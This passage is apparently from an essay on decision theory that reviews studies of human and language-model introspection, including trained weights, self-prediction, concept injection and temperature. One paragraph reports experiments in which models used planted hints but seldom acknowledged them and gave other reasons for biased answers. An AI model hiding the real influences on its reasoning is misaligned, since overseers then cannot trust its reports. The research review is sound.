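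Kozuch and Nichols tested how much access people think they have to their own minds. Students agreed more strongly that they could usually see what led them to a decision (5.47 on a seven-point scale) than what led them to an urge (4.69). Another group read about the pill experiment without learning what the volunteers had said afterwards. Half failed a comprehension check, but those who passed tended to expect that the volunteers would have known they were blaming the pill. So these students seem to have been most confident about decision-making, the mental process that matters most to decision theory, and to have overestimated people's access to it.

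### Stated weights and revealed weights

More recent work has found introspection to be more accurate. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 Americans for each of three studies. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, which differed on nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts. The researchers compared these reports with the weights and shortcuts that best explained the choices.

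A correlation of 1 means that a person's reported weights rose and fell exactly in line with the revealed ones, and 0 means no relation. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which made a correlation of 1 easy to reach. Without such people, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

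The participants were less accurate about their method. Only 35 to 47 per cent correctly identified the combination of shortcuts that best fitted their choices, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. This matters here because the method is closer to an algorithm, while the weights are numbers the algorithm uses. Someone choosing a home can know that location matters most to her without knowing whether she weighs it against everything else or simply takes the home with the best location.

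Morris and colleagues tested whether these people were just inferring their weights from their own choices. They showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for estimating that person's weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. The people choosing therefore knew something that their choices didn't reveal. This counts against the idea that people know no more about their decisions than a well-informed stranger does. It doesn't refute Carruthers, since he allows that people have extra evidence about themselves to interpret.

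The results also conflict less with the older studies than they seem to. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, a condition Nisbett and Wilson hadn't tested. They also showed people nine obvious, plausible influences, and Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report such influences accurately. The hiring manager's list doesn't include resemblance to herself, so she could report exactly how she weighs test scores against experience and still miss the main reason for her choices. Choosing a home also involves little temptation, so these studies provide little evidence about the self-serving errors that Yudkowsky attributed to corrupted hardware.

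Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, whose average prediction was a correlation of 0.44, much lower than the actual result. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher. But the accuracy of individual participants in the study ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured explained much of the difference, including questionnaires about how much insight people thought they had. An agent that has to put a probability on its self-description shouldn't rely much on how well it feels it knows itself. Its record on past tests would be a better guide.

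### Language models with known weights

Researchers studying people have to estimate how much weight a person actually gives each attribute from the choices that person makes. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy, Morris and colleagues (2025) could train a language model to use weights they already knew. They used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, and invented 100 characters who each chose among one kind of thing. "Macbeth", for example, was always choosing a flat to buy. They drew five weights at random for each character, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They then trained the models on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights.

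The models learned the preferences well. The weights revealed by their new choices correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the weights the researchers had drawn. In separate sessions, without seeing any of their choices, the models reported how heavily they were weighing each attribute. These reports correlated with the weights revealed by their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which hadn't learned the preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result.

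Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For 100 new characters, whose preferences the models had to make up for themselves, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This second improvement is harder to interpret, because the new characters' preferences weren't random and a model could partly guess them from what people usually like.

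It isn't obvious how bad a correlation of 0.54 is. Suppose an agent predicts its own choices from the weights it reports. If options differ at random on each attribute, positive and negative weights roughly balance, and the agent really does add up weighted attributes, then its prediction is right with probability

1 − arccos(r)/π

where r is the correlation. The table applies this formula to the results as a rough guide.

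| Who reports the weights | Correlation with revealed weights | Approximate chance of predicting a choice |
|---|---|---|
| People who chose homes | 0.80 to 0.86 | 80 to 83% |
| Observers of people who chose homes | 0.63 | 72% |
| People who chose films | 0.57 | 69% |
| Observers of people who chose films | 0.32 | 60% |
| GPT-4o before training in reporting | 0.54 | 68% |
| GPT-4o after training in reporting | 0.74 | 77% |
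| GPT-4o without the learned preferences | 0.10 | 53% |

A coin toss would be right half the time. Even the best figure is far below the almost 99.9 per cent accuracy that the tickle defence needed in the smoking example, although that was for a report about a single urge. Most of the wrong predictions would be about choices between nearly equal options, where choosing the other option would leave the agent only slightly worse off. This is less reassuring in Newcomb's problem, where a small error about oneself can cost a million dollars.

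The correlations also do not detect one kind of systematic error. Someone who overstated all her weights by the same amount would get a perfect correlation, but could still mispredict her choices. Morris and colleagues therefore measured the average gap between reported and revealed weights. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap was 0.12 to 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films.

Plunkett and colleagues point out that the training that gave their models preferences may also have taught the models to describe those preferences correctly, so they don't claim that the models were introspecting. The same doubt applies to an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to take risks and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), later work on the mechanism found that a direction specific to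 the trained tendency in the model's internal activity could capture this ability. That sounds more like a learned description than a general ability to inspect oneself. A learned description is good enough for many purposes, but it wouldn't reveal a flipped bit.

A model may also fail to mention an influence that it is able to describe. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a question. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. In related experiments, models usually gave other reasons for a biased answer, like the volunteers who attributed their tolerance of shocks to their old radios.

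### Whether a model knows itself better than another model does

Researchers can use a second model as Morris and colleagues used observers. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained another on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it used information the records didn't contain. But when Song and colleagues compared models' stated judgements about grammar with the probabilities the models gave to sentences, a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence mixed.

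One explanation for why models predict themselves better than they predict others is that similar models predict each other well, and a model is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which researchers found no further advantage after controlling for similarity. According to the paper, models predict themselves better because they have the same learned concepts as themselves, not because they are aware of how they process information.

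A model could also predict itself by working out its answer and then reporting some feature of it. Binder and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, and it would be useful self-knowledge. If a lasting fault had turned A1 into A2, the machine could correctly predict A2's output by running through the decision in advance, even if its stored label was still "A1". But the prediction would be wrong if a bit flipped only during the real decision. An agent using this method also learns what it will do without learning which rule it follows. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a test in which models had to predict which of two equally suitable rules they would use, and all of them did only slightly better than chance. People, too, had more trouble describing their method than their weights.

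### The sceptics' tests

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a model's report must meet two conditions to count as introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on the model's internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone, and the model must represent something about its own processing, not merely use it. For example, a model uses its internal states to judge whether a film review is positive, but nobody would call that introspection.

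Singh and colleagues tested the first condition on an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues about how models settle conflicts between what they have learned and what they read. For example, a model may have learned that the capital of France is Paris and then read that it is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured which belief was stronger inside the model, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier that saw only the model's initial numerical codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome". On two versions of the measure, Gemma 3-27B was right 48 and 42 per cent of the time, and the classifier 57 and 50 per cent. So the model's success doesn't show that it consulted its own beliefs.

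This objection doesn't work against the study by Plunkett and colleagues, because nobody could guess random weights from the question. Singh and colleagues accept that the study's controls are strong and object only that the models may have relied on stored knowledge about themselves. They grant that Binder's result may meet the first condition, but say that a model that simulates its own answer doesn't meet the second. The first condition seems more important for choosing an algorithm, because an agent that reliably knows what it will do can use that knowledge even if it has no representation of its own thinking.

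The other experiment they examined is close to the case of the flipped bit. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, altered the internal activity of Claude models by adding a pattern that represented a concept. The models sometimes detected the change. Singh and colleagues suspected that the models had detected only that something was unusual. Without access to the same Claude model, they tested four openly available models and added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its internal activity. The models often reported tampering in this condition too, even after they were told to distinguish the two cases.

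An unspecific alarm could still be useful. The trading program that was about to sell everything only had to be stopped for a check, and some false alarms caused by strange inputs would be acceptable. But the alarm wouldn't identify which algorithm the program was actually running. An agent like Psy-Kosh's could lower its probability for A1, but it couldn't determine which other candidate's probability to raise.

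### Slips between the decision and the act

Studies of introspection rarely look at what happens after a decision. One exception, perhaps accidental, concerns a setting called temperature. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and a separate step then picks one at random. The temperature determines how often this step picks an unlikely word. These unlikely picks resemble the random moves of the program walking along the cliff.

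Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), tested whether a model needs special access to itself to do this. They had four models write sentences at low and high temperatures, then compared each model's judgement of its own setting with the judgements of other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the models' reports followed the style of the text rather than the actual setting. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted that of other models.

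This isn't surprising, since the random step happens after the model finishes its calculation. The model has to judge its own randomness from the results, as an onlooker would. Evidence from results may be all SilasBarta's agent needs, because the agent can estimate a degradation distribution from a record of what it attempted and what it did.

The studies of weights can't distinguish what participants decided from what they did. Participants chose by clicking on a home or naming a flat, and the researchers worked out the true weights from those choices. If a participant meant to choose one home but clicked on the other, the researchers would count the slip as part of how she decides, and an accurate report of her intentions would look slightly wrong. To separate decisions from slips, researchers would have to record the decision before the act. For instance, they could ask a dieter to write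 down each morning what she has decided to eat, then compare that with what she has eaten by the evening.
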